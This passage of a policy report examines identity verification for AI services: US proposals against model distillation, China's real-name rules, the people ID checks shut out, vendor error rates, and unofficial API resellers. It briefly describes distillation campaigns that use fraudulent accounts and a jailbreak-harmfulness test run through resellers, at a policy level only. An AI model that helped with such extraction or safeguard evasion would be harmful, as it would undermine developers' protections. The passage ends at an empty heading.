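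CNAS's proposal for American companies relies on cooperation. CNAS wants developers, cloud companies and routing services such as OpenRouter to share warning signs through an industry forum. It also wants CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to write guidance on verifying business customers.

*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the think tank IAPS, proposes that NIST explore a framework of minimum standards for access controls, monitoring, prevention and response. The framework is meant mostly for smaller model providers, cloud platforms and routing services that don't know how to defend themselves. The memo doesn't assign anyone to enforce the standards, and NIST is not a regulator. The standards could still become binding in practice if developers refused to supply resellers that ignored them.

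Biosecurity groups, including the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, have promoted managed access to biological AI tools. A developer would leave low-risk tools open to everyone and give the riskiest ones only to users whose identity, institution and purpose it had checked. The threshold for checks would depend on what a tool can do, so they could apply to a small specialized model trained with little computing power.

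Companies that make DNA to order already run similar checks. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, check both the sequence and the customer, and keep their records for at least eight years. The comparison is limited because DNA companies ship to a physical address, while AI companies send text to an account.

| Proposal | Who would check whom | Threshold | Records | Who would enforce it |
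|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, foreign intermediaries | Routing services would check their users | A documented role in distillation | Not specified | BIS, through the Entity List |
| CNAS, American providers | Providers would check suspicious new intermediaries | Resemblance to a listed company | Not specified | BIS guidance, backed by sanctions if the President approves them |
| IAPS | Providers, clouds and routing services would control access | None given | Not specified | Nobody named |
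| Managed access in biology | Developers would check researchers | The danger of the tool | No common rule | Mostly the developers themselves |

The blanks in the table are a serious weakness in these proposals. A bank knows which documents to collect, how long to keep them and which supervisor will inspect them. Congress would have to make most of the difficult decisions itself to turn any of the proposals into a working rule.

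### How could a mandate work?

It would be better to require checks only for restricted abilities, such as writing exploits, and to drop the requirement once open-weight models have the same abilities. A rule covering every user of a large model would be simple to write but would burden many people who pose no danger. The narrower rule would require a regulator to test models regularly, which is more work than counting training operations.

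If only developers had to verify customers, abusers would buy from a reseller or other intermediary. But extending the duty to every intermediary would require a company whose software drafts hospital letters to verify each nurse. The duty could instead cover only intermediaries that let customers write their own prompts to a model with loosened safeguards, which would exempt the hospital software. Foreign resellers might ignore an American law, but the developer could make the check a condition of supply and cut off resellers that failed an audit.

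Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays when a verified customer causes harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. A company liable for everything its customers did would turn away anyone slightly unusual. But it would have no reason to look further into its customers if collecting a passport were enough to protect it from liability. The undercover experiments with banks suggest that this second danger is real. A law could limit protection from liability to companies that also watched for misuse and passed undercover tests.

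Sharing blacklists would stop a banned customer from moving to another company, but it would also spread mistakes. Suppose three companies each wrongly refuse 2 percent of honest applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three would refuse about 8 honest applicants in a million. If a refusal by the first company also shut applicants out of the other two, the number would be 20,000. The real difference would be smaller, because someone with a damaged passport may be refused by every company anyway. Companies should treat a competitor's warning as a reason to review an account, then decide for themselves whether to close it.

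CNAS suggests that companies share hashes, which are short codes computed from data, instead of the data itself. If two companies compute the same code from two suspicious prompts, they know the prompts match without showing them to each other. With simple hashes, changing one word produces a completely different code, so distillers who send thousands of variations of a request would escape detection unless the forum used a method that also recognizes similar prompts. CNAS would keep personal information about legitimate users out of the exchange, but that wouldn't protect a legitimate user whom a company has mistaken for a distiller.

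An appeal would help with such mistakes. The FRONTIER Act offers developers a hearing but doesn't create one for a customer who loses access because of an order. A mandate should require the company to give a general reason, allow a second attempt with different documents, and let an outside reviewer look at the case. The review should have a fixed time limit, because an appeal that takes three months would do little for a small security firm in the middle of a contract.

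The last decision is what the government may see. An AI company that verifies its users stores their names with their conversations, which often reveal more than bank transactions do. The model theft bill would set up a voluntary channel for developers to send the Commerce Department confidential information about attacks. IAPS wants the bill to let officials share that information with other parts of the government, under rules for handling it. Such sharing makes sense for a list of fraudulent accounts, but a mandate should require a court order before officials can connect a named person with their prompts, except in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Companies could keep identity records separate from conversations so that a routine request for one doesn't expose the other.

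### Objections to a mandate

Civil-liberties groups have long opposed laws that make people identify themselves before they can read or speak online. In the United States, they can cite *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision that protected anonymous political leaflets. But in 2025 the Court rejected a challenge that the American Civil Liberties Union had helped bring against a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling relied on the state's power to keep children away from material they have no right to see, which would be a much weaker justification for a passport check on every adult who uses a chatbot. A narrow rule for people who want help attacking computer systems would have a better chance in court and would not affect ordinary conversations.

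Researchers worry that the model theft bill defines an attack too broadly. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that the definition relies on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that change often and forbid many harmless activities. The bill's wording supports this concern, because it counts any foreigner who carries out a model extraction attack as an "entity of concern", whatever their country. A Canadian student who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could therefore fit the definition.

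That student's university might forbid the project, even though the bill's sanctions are optional and nobody expects Washington to freeze the student's assets. Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against anyone on the public list, since that evidence would probably come largely from the AI companies. These changes would barely weaken the bill, because the large campaigns that prompted it used thousands of fraudulent accounts and would still fall under the narrower definition.

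Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that anyone yet knows how much distillation matters. Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Moonshot or MiniMax, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study this before Congress adopts stronger measures. In the meantime, the government could pursue fraudulent access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

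That law gives ID checks some legal force even if Congress leaves them voluntary, at least against people American courts can reach. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the law, but getting past a barrier with someone else's credentials can be. An appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had done that on a state website. A distiller who passes an ID check under a false name may therefore be in more legal trouble than one who only ignores a clause in the terms.

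For small firms, the main objection is cost. For example, verifying 5,000 users at $2 each would cost a company $10,000, and if the checks wrongly refused 2 percent of honest users, staff would have about 100 cases to resolve. Amazon could easily afford this, but a two-person startup might give up the product. Large companies object too. Just Security reports that industry groups have complained about the burden the model theft bill could put on cloud providers, which would have to screen customers for links to listed Chinese companies.

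Requiring identity checks only for restricted abilities would spare most startups, because few resell tools for writing exploits. Those that do could rely on a check the developer or cloud company had already made, so customers wouldn't have to prove their identity to each company separately. The startup would still have to report suspicious use, since it may be the only company in the chain that knows which customer sent the request.

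## How does China tie AI use to real names?

China requires identity verification for AI services offered to the public, even harmless ones, while American lawmakers are still debating such a requirement. An AI company can comply without seeing an ID by collecting the user's mobile number, which the phone company has already tied to an identity document.

### Where the duty comes from

The link between AI use and real names starts with phone registration. Rules in force since September 2013, translated by DigiChina as *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* (2013), require phone companies to inspect a valid identity document before they connect a number. The companies record the customer's name, address and document number, and keep the record until two years after the service ends. They must turn away anyone who uses a forged document or someone else's.

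The Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 2017, applies the same idea online. Article 26 of the current text, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), covers services "such as information publication or instant messaging". Operators must require users to provide their true identity and must refuse service to those who don't. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), amendments in force since January 1, 2026, increased fines and extended the law's reach abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* says they did not alter operators' obligations.

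The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, mostly settle whether real-name rules cover chatbots, which aren't obviously publishing or messaging services because their answers go only to the person who asked. Deep synthesis is the Chinese regulators' term for creating or altering text, images, sound or video with AI, and it explicitly includes question-and-answer dialogue. Article 9, as translated in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), requires providers to verify users' real identities, which they can do with a mobile number, an ID card number, an organization's registration code or the state's online identity service. It also bars providers from offering "information publication services" to unverified users. Read literally, the article requires providers to verify everyone but bans them from serving unverified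 users only when the service is publishing.

China's best-known AI rules, the 2023 interim measures for generative AI, have no real-name clause. The April 2023 draft had one, but regulators deleted it from the final text, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows that providers must sign a service agreement with registered users and must not collect unnecessary personal information. The deletion probably changed little, because the deep synthesis duty remained. The law firm Latham & Watkins still listed real-identity verification among providers' obligations in July 2026. But the ban on unnecessary collection gives providers a good reason to ask for a phone number instead of an ID card scan.

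The newest rules took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover AI that imitates a person's character and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user, such as a virtual companion. Customer service bots, work assistants and ordinary question-and-answer tools are exempt if they don't do this. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must have users register and give necessary details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact.

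The age requirement addresses a weakness of phone checks. If a 12-year-old signs up with a phone registered to her mother, the check identifies the mother. Providers of human-like AI must take effective steps to identify minors and may not offer them virtual partners or relatives. If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider has to alert the guardian or emergency contact. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("The main line of regulation and compliance boundaries for human-like AI interaction"; Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators have also consulted on separate rules for digital virtual humans.

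| Rules | What the provider must do | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone registration, 2013 | Inspect an identity document, record its details and refuse fakes | Show a valid document |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 26 | Require true identity information or refuse service | Supply it to get the service |
| Deep synthesis provisions, Article 9 | Verify the user's real identity | No separate duty in this article |
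| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Sign a service agreement and collect only necessary data | Enter into the agreement when registering |
| Human-like AI measures, 2026 | Require registration, age and contact details, and identify minors | Supply those details |

Under the Cybersecurity Law, operators and their responsible staff can be fined for skipping an identity check. A user who refuses the check doesn't get the service. The user's main legal risk comes from registering a phone number with a forged or borrowed ID, which can lead to penalties under the laws on identity cards and public order.

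### From sign-up to first prompt

China's rules let providers choose how to verify a user's identity. A user might sign up for Doubao, the chatbot from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, with a mobile number, while another service might ask for an ID number.

A user's phone company inspected her identity card when she bought her number, perhaps years ago. A chatbot that relies on that number can text her a code to enter. Entering it shows that she has the phone, but there is no selfie or liveness check. She then accepts the service agreement. Doubao's March 2024 privacy policy requires a guardian's consent for users under 14, according to *Doubao expands behavioral data collection and establishes minimum age* (Hu, 2024).

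When she sends her first prompt, Doubao can store it with her account, since the same policy lists dialogue content among the data it collects. The deep synthesis provisions require the provider to review prompts and answers, by software or by hand. If the provider finds illegal content, it must keep a record and report the content to the authorities. It can also warn her, restrict her account or close it.

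At this point the phone company knows who she is but doesn't know what she asked Doubao, which may not have her name. The police can connect her name to her questions by asking Doubao for the phone number and the phone company for its owner. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies with lawful investigations, and it doesn't mention a court order. The law also requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months, though it doesn't specify whether these include whole conversations.

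The name registered to a phone number isn't always that of the person using the AI service. A company can register numbers under its business license, and the record then lists the company and the employee who did the paperwork. Anyone who briefly borrows an unlocked phone can also receive the verification code.

There has been concern that DeepSeek's case could allow the two sets of records to be combined without a police request. Researchers warned that code on its website could send user information to a state-owned telecoms company (Tau, 2025, *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*). If that company also supplied the user's phone number, it could connect the login with an identity document.

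People outside China may not face these checks. In the English version of its terms, DeepSeek (2026) lets users register with an email address or a third-party account. They must give truthful information, but an email address isn't linked to an ID card as a Chinese phone number is.

### What changes for developers?

The 2023 measures treat a company that offers generative AI through an API as a provider, just like one that runs a chatbot. They also cover a company that builds a public service on someone else's model. Suppose a startup in Hangzhou uses DeepSeek's API to build a homework app. DeepSeek deals with the startup, which has to verify the students and parents who use the app. DeepSeek can therefore answer the students' questions without learning their names.

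DeepSeek's January 2025 API terms similarly require developers to manage their end users' behavior and sign agreements with them (DeepSeek, 2025). Developers use the same account for the API as for the chatbot and must not share their keys. The English terms contain no separate identity check for API customers.

SiliconFlow is a Beijing company that sells API access to AI models. Its *SiliconCloud 平台产品用户协议* (2025) ("SiliconCloud platform user agreement") provides for identity checks where the law requires them and for the suspension of customers who fail them. It also forbids buying or selling API keys without the company's consent.

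The 2023 measures don't apply to AI that an organization develops or uses without offering it to the public. If the Hangzhou startup built a tool only for its own accountants, the measures would not require the startup to sign them up as users.

China makes the company that serves the public responsible for knowing its users. In principle, this closes the gap that intermediaries leave in American developers' checks, but only if resellers comply, and those that operate in secret have little reason to.

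### The national network identity

Since July 15, 2025, people in China have also been able to prove their identity online through a state-run service that gives each applicant a network number and a network certificate. The Ministry of Public Security, the internet regulator and four other departments issued the rules for the service.

The number is a string of letters and digits that corresponds to one person but contains no readable personal details. Huanqiu's *什么是国家网络身份认证* ("What is national network identity authentication?") quotes Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University, who compares it to an ID card number because it is unique and lasts for life. Unlike an ID card number, it doesn't reveal the holder's birth date, sex or place of registration. The certificate carries the number and can be a QR code that a service scans.

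Applicants need an official app and a valid identity document. The Chinese Ministry of Public Security's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025) ("Measures for the national network identity authentication public service") accepts Chinese identity cards, several permits for people from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and foreigners' permanent residence cards. Unlike the phone rules, it doesn't list ordinary foreign passports.

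If a user chooses this method, the platform normally receives only the result of the check. It may not then demand readable identity details unless another law requires them or the user agrees. If the law requires a platform to keep details from the document, the state service can supply the minimum necessary with the user's consent. The service can also tell the platform the user's age group, which could help AI companies that have to identify minors.

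The service is voluntary for both users and platforms. Platforms must offer equal service to people who verify themselves in other ways, and government departments must keep other methods available. But someone who declines the network number must still give a phone number or other proof of identity wherever the law requires it.

Supporters present the service as a privacy measure. According to *关于起草《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法（征求意见稿）》的说明*, a note by China's Ministry of Public Security explaining the 2024 draft, platforms had been using real-name rules to justify collecting and keeping too much personal information. *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, also listed supporting the digital economy as an aim.

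Critics worry more about the government than about the platforms. *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a joint statement by the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19, warned that the draft would further restrict free expression and access to information and make human rights defenders' work harder. The groups described the draft as requiring internet users to register, but the ministry's note called applications voluntary. The final rules are voluntary too, so that part of the criticism doesn't match the text, though officials or platforms could still pressure people to sign up.

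Both sides have a point. A chatbot company that never receives an ID number can't leak it, but the service sends every check through a government system, which could in principle record which platforms each person has joined. Police can already trace a particular account to its user through the phone company. A central record would also let them look up all the accounts a person has registered through the service.

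The rules allow the service to collect only the data it needs for authentication. It may not use that data for other purposes without separate consent, unless another law allows it. Where the law requires secrecy, the service may withhold the usual notice about how it handles personal data. Its privacy protections therefore depend heavily on these exceptions and on how agencies interpret them.

### What is known about enforcement and effects

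Regulators first order an operator that skips identity checks to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $74,000), which is tiny for a company the size of ByteDance. Regulators can also shut down an app or revoke its license, and the deep synthesis provisions let them suspend new registrations when they find large security risks. App stores have to remove or suspend services that break the rules. These measures could hurt a chatbot company much more than the fine, but it is unclear how often regulators have used them over missing identity checks.

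There is also little evidence on self-censorship. Users have reason to hold back because they know that providers must review their prompts and report illegal ones. But the warning from CHRD and ARTICLE 19 is a prediction about a draft and doesn't measure what people have stopped asking. Chinese providers must also block politically sensitive content, so even if users asked fewer political questions, the main reason might be that they had learned the chatbot won't answer, rather than that they had to give their names.

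The rules' effect on fraud is also unclear. The network identity measures cite China's law against telecom and online fraud, which shows that officials hope to reduce fraud, not that the service has done so. South Korea's real-name rule for websites and Russia's ID requirement for SIM cards are not encouraging precedents. The price of verifying a fake account with a mainland Chinese number would show how much of an obstacle registration is, but only if it covered numbers that pass AI companies' checks.

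Companies expect some trade in accounts. SiliconFlow restricts the sale of keys, and DeepSeek forbids users to transfer their accounts or give them away, but neither contract shows how common such trade is. The attacker in the South Korean bank case probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller. If that reseller served the public in mainland China, it had a duty to verify its customers, so either it ignored that duty or its check didn't stop the attacker.

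### How the American checks differ

| | China's real-name rules | OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make users traceable, as part of protecting national security and public order | Limit misuse, distillation and banned users' return, and meet legal duties |
| Scope | Public AI services in general, whatever the model can do | Selected customers, capabilities and suspicious accounts |
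| Usual proof | A registered phone number may be enough | A physical ID and possibly a selfie, or company records |
| Who can see the records | Phone companies and AI providers each hold part; police can ask for both | The developer and its vendors; governments through legal demands |
| Remedies | Complaints to the provider or regulators, and correction of wrong data | Retries and appeals on the company's terms |

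The Chinese check is shallower than the ones in American trusted access programs, but it affects far more people. Someone who wants a poem goes through the same check as someone who wants working exploit code. A phone number can help police find the person who wanted exploit code afterwards, but it doesn't show whether that person works for a security firm or has permission to test a network. The American programs cover those questions, and they don't apply to most people who want poems. Copying the Chinese rules would therefore do little to keep dangerous capabilities away from a first-time offender who doesn't expect to be caught.

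Chinese users have more remedies on paper. Providers must set up an appeals channel and publish time limits for replies. Users can have inaccurate personal information corrected or complain to the authorities. DeepSeek's English terms also let users object if the company suspects their registration details are false, but DeepSeek alone decides whether the objection is valid.

These remedies are most useful against a company's mistakes. They help much less when the police have obtained a user's prompts, because the regulators who would hear the complaint belong to the same government. Article 30 doesn't require anyone to tell the user about a police request, so the user may never learn of it.

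## Who is shut out by identity checks?

Identity checks and the rules around them can shut out honest people who live in a country the provider doesn't serve, have no document it accepts, or fail the check even though their document is genuine.

### Countries the companies don't serve

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of places where people may use their models. The table compares OpenAI's API list and Google's Gemini API list, both from mid-2026, with the list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, from spring 2026.

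| Place | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | No | Yes |

About 1.7 billion people live in the places that all three leave out, most of them in China. People in places missing from Google's list may still have access to Gemini, because the company suggests that they try it through Vertex AI, its cloud platform.

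All three companies are American and must obey the same sanctions, so differences between their lists help separate legal bans from company choices. US sanctions restrict most business with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which leaves the companies little choice about those countries. But if OpenAI and Google can both serve Ethiopia, US law presumably doesn't stop Anthropic from doing so. Roughly half a billion people live in the 13 countries that OpenAI serves and Anthropic doesn't. Several of these countries are at war or under partial sanctions, which makes customers harder to screen, but Anthropic's list doesn't include a reason for each omission.

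US law has not generally forbidden American companies to answer questions from ordinary people in China, though the June 2026 order briefly forbade this for two Claude models. A company that served the Chinese public would also have to follow China's rules on real names and content.

Location rules can also shut out people who have left a restricted country. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country. It also warns that customers may have trouble logging in while traveling in one, and sometimes after they return home. Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* says users need a phone number from a supported location to log in.

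A Russian exile in Georgia would need a bank card issued outside Russia to pay OpenAI. If OpenAI asked for ID, it wouldn't accept the exile's Russian passport, because the document must come from a supported country, but it might accept a Georgian residence permit.

### Anthropic's rule on ownership

A company whose owners are in a restricted country can't gain access by opening an office abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, regardless of where the organization operates.

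Anthropic won't serve a company that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by a Chinese company. For example, it would refuse a startup in Singapore if a Cayman Islands holding company owned 60 percent of it and a Shenzhen company owned all of the holding company. If the holding company owned only 40 percent, the startup would pass the ownership test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Shenzhen company controlled it in some other way. The test covers ownership by companies, not the nationality of individual owners, so it wouldn't exclude a Berlin bakery that a Chinese citizen owns personally.

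Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can force companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, even when the companies operate abroad and their staff would rather refuse. It also worries that subsidiaries will distill Claude. These are reasonable fears about a large Chinese technology company. But the rule, as worded in 2025, covers every unsupported region, so it also shuts out the Nairobi subsidiary of an Ethiopian software firm. The firm could use OpenAI's models in either Ethiopia or Kenya.

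### People without an accepted document

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The number has fallen from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half of these people are children whose births were never registered, which leaves about 400 million adults at most.

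Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) reports that over 85 percent of people without ID live in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, and that 412 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa. About 80 percent of adults in that region have ID, while coverage is nearly universal in most other regions.

The World Bank's 2021 *ID4D Global Dataset* found that women in low-income countries were 8 percentage points less likely than men to have ID. The newer data still show a significant gap in 12 developing economies, including a 20-point gap in Niger. In the countries with the widest gaps, 47 percent of women without ID said they would have to travel too far to apply, and 42 percent lacked the necessary paperwork, which often requires an ID to get.

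Few of these people are trying to use a frontier model today, since many have no smartphone or internet connection. The World Bank's figure is therefore a guide to how many people would fail if everyone had to show ID, rather than a count of the people AI companies have turned away.

Some people without ID are shut out before they reach an AI company's identity check, because they can't get a phone number. In 155 countries, people need ID to register a mobile number, and 41 percent of adults without ID say they can't buy a SIM card. When logging in to Claude requires a phone number, users in those countries have already gone through an identity check by their phone company.

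An unknown number of people have an ID that identity checks don't accept. OpenAI and Anthropic accept only physical, unexpired, undamaged government documents with a photo. Someone whose passport expired last week can't use it for verification, even though it identifies them as well as it did before. At least 14 countries issue their national ID on paper, which may be hard for software to authenticate.

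Refusing digital IDs is harder to defend. Eichholtzer (2026), in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, counts 89 countries with digital ID systems. Checking the digital signature on such an ID gives a service better evidence than a photograph of a plastic card, because the signature is harder to forge. But the companies would have to connect to many national systems, and they may have decided that too few customers would benefit.

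Applicants also need a way to take the photos. Anthropic asks for a phone with a camera, while OpenAI accepts any device that can capture a clear image. About 68 percent of adults worldwide have a smartphone, according to World Bank figures reported by India Strategic, so nearly a third would have to borrow one.

### Refugees and unregistered organizations

Refugees may have a valid claim to stay in a country but no document that an AI company accepts. The World Bank found that foreigners could register in the national ID system in at least 94 countries, just over half of those it studied. Elsewhere, a refugee may have only an old passport and be afraid to ask the government they fled for a new one.

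OpenAI accepts residence permits and work authorization cards, which should help many refugees who have settled legally. Anthropic doesn't list them among its examples, but a government permit with a photo seems to fit its general rule. A card from the UN refugee agency fits neither company's rules, because no government issued it.

Organizations can have a similar problem. A neighborhood charity, an open-source project or an informal workshop may lack the business registration number that Anthropic asks for, or the official documents that OpenAI may request.

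Members of such a group can verify themselves as individuals, which is enough for most uses but not for Anthropic's Red Team Access. That program requires testing firms without stronger credentials to have been registered for at least a year. This rule makes shell companies less useful to criminals, but it also keeps out honest new firms.

### People who fail with a genuine ID

The fullest independent test of who fails identity checks comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), a US government agency that helps other agencies buy technology. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial systems on 3,991 people across the United States. Participants used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each system. The researchers counted any rejection of a genuine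 person as a failure, whether it came from the document check, the face match or the liveness check.

The researchers gave the systems animal names to hide the vendors' identities. One system, Hedgehog, rejected 53.1 percent of genuine people. The table shows the results for the other four.

| System | Genuine people rejected | Range for equal treatment | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
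| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black people and people with darker skin, rejected more often |

To set these ranges, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from their participants and measured how much each group's rejection rate varied by chance. They compared groups by race, age, sex and skin tone, which participants had reported themselves on a scale of ten shades. Among these four systems, no age group or sex had a rejection rate outside the range.

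With Dingo, more than 213 of every 1,000 Black applicants would fail, compared with 158 of every 1,000 applicants overall. But a system can treat groups differently and still count as fair in this study. Badger's range is so wide that it could reject 7 percent of one group and 22 percent of another and still be counted as fair.

Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't retry after a failure. The rates cover only first attempts, and fewer people would fail for good if they could retake a bad photo. Even so, the best system's failure rate was only about as low as the 11 percent that a service at NIST's limits for documents and faces might reject.

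The Department of Homeland Security has since tested each part of the process separately. In the document test, four of seven systems rejected too many genuine American IDs to meet the department's minimum standard, and five accepted too many fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 percent of fakes, so a high rejection rate does not guarantee security.

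Face matching went better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the department tested 16 systems on 1,632 volunteers. Ten met the minimum standard, but three failed to match genuine users more than half the time. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, a couple of vendors' systems had more trouble extracting ID portraits for some demographic groups than for others.

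Vendors' own statements are more favorable. Shufti says its face matcher wrongly rejected fewer than 0.68 percent of genuine users in the government's test, and Paravision claims fewer than 0.08 percent. The department didn't publish the vendors' names with the results, so the public hears mostly from companies that did well. Still, their figures suggest that a careful buyer can find a system with few errors.

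The evidence on age is more limited. Paravision says the department found higher error rates among older people in some active liveness checks, in which users must do something such as turn their head. Paravision sells a rival method that requires no action from users, so it has an interest in repeating that finding.

All these tests used American documents, and no independent test appears to have published error rates by country. A system that reads a California license well may be less accurate on a worn identity card in another alphabet. It is also unclear how Persona would compare. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reproduces GSA's 2023 list of vendors for its study, and Persona isn't on it.

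### Researchers who buy from unofficial sellers

People whom a provider won't serve, including some scientists, often get access another way. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and ignore the developers' regional limits. Researchers use them because official access is expensive, hard to pay for or unavailable where they live. Most of these researchers worked in places such as China. The study doesn't single out ID checks as a cause, but a check that stops an honest researcher gives them one more reason to use these services.

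Zhang and colleagues first examined papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects whose published code called a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and found 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

From September to December 2025, the team bought access to eight models from each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. It sent each endpoint questions that different models answer differently, then compared the replies with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46 percent) appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but their answers differed from its known replies by an unusual amount. In tests on endpoints the team had set up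 itself, the method wrongly flagged a correctly labeled endpoint only 3 percent of the time, so false alarms can't explain most of the mismatches.

Some of the substitutions were harmless, such as a newer version of Gemini in place of an older one. Others were drastic, such as two services that advertised GPT-5 but gave answers that resembled those of a small open-weight model. Paying more did not reliably get customers better answers.

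Even when sellers supplied the right model, it could perform badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 84 percent of questions from a medical licensing exam through the official API but only about 37 percent through the three sellers, though its fingerprint matched the official version's. The sellers may have switched off its reasoning to save money.

A paper that attributes such results to Gemini would badly underrate the model. Safety research can make the opposite mistake and judge the model safer than it is. On one test of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, Gemini's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official API but about 0.67 through the sellers. Scientists with official access who tried to repeat a study done through a seller would get different results and might not know why.

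The study tested only three services and didn't repeat the 187 papers' experiments, so it doesn't show that the papers are wrong. Some endpoints passed every test. But researchers who didn't check their seller at the time can't be sure which model they studied, and neither can their readers. Zhang and colleagues give an illustrative estimate that redoing 30 percent of the papers would cost $115,000 to $140,000 in staff time and API fees.

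### The companies' defense

OpenAI and Anthropic check only some of their customers, so most people in supported countries can use the companies' ordinary models without showing ID. Anthropic says it asks for only the information it needs to verify someone.

The companies also have a fair argument for accepting only a few types of document. Each extra type gives forgers another document to imitate, and the government's document tests suggest that software already accepts too many fakes. A reviewer who can make exceptions can also be fooled or bribed. These reasons support strict checks for restricted abilities more than for routine coding.

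### How could companies let more people in?

The simplest remedy is to require no ID check for low-risk access. This helps everyone without an accepted document and reduces safety only slightly, because open-weight models can already do much of the same everyday work. A provider could also include people without a SIM card by letting them log in with an email address and limiting how much they use the model.

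Companies could accept more kinds of proof of identity for access to restricted abilities. They could start with digital IDs that have a signature the service can verify, then add refugee documents and recently expired passports, perhaps with a second document. Eichholtzer suggests digital credentials could help refugees and migrants carry proof of who they are across borders. Since a credential that requires an expensive phone would exclude the poorest people, she recommends alternatives such as a QR code printed on paper.

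Institutions could vouch for people they know. A university that has employed a refugee for two years has better evidence of that person's identity than a stranger looking at a passport photo. NIST's guidelines similarly let a reference vouch for an applicant and a trained "trusted referee" help those who lack the usual evidence. Some institutions might sell their endorsement, so a provider should stop accepting endorsements from any that repeatedly vouch for abusers.

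Vouching could also help unregistered groups. An established software foundation could confirm that an open-source project is real and name the people who run it.

People whose genuine ID is rejected mostly need a human to review their case. Suppose 10,000 honest people apply, the software rejects 15 percent of them, and half of those pass on a second attempt. Reviewing the remaining 750 cases at ten minutes each would take staff about 125 hours. OpenAI, which doesn't override results manually, could easily afford that. Providers should also ask their vendors for rejection rates by country, skin tone and age, and publish them.

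None of this helps people in unsupported countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers there ask a co-author in a supported country to run the experiments through the official API. The co-author would have to do the work personally, since OpenAI may block customers who offer access to people in unsupported countries. Zhang and colleagues also suggest cheaper academic access and a way for outsiders to verify that an endpoint runs the advertised model. Scientists who don't need a frontier model can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model themselves.

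Anthropic could help the most people by reviewing the 13 countries that OpenAI serves and it does not. It could publish any legal or security reason it has for excluding a country. If it has no such reason for excluding Ethiopia, for example, a student in Addis Ababa should be able to use Claude on the same terms as one in Nairobi.

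## How safe are the identity documents that users hand over?

When a user photographs a passport for an AI company, the image usually goes to a verification vendor, which may keep it long after the check. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used a vendor called Persona.

### Who receives the data?

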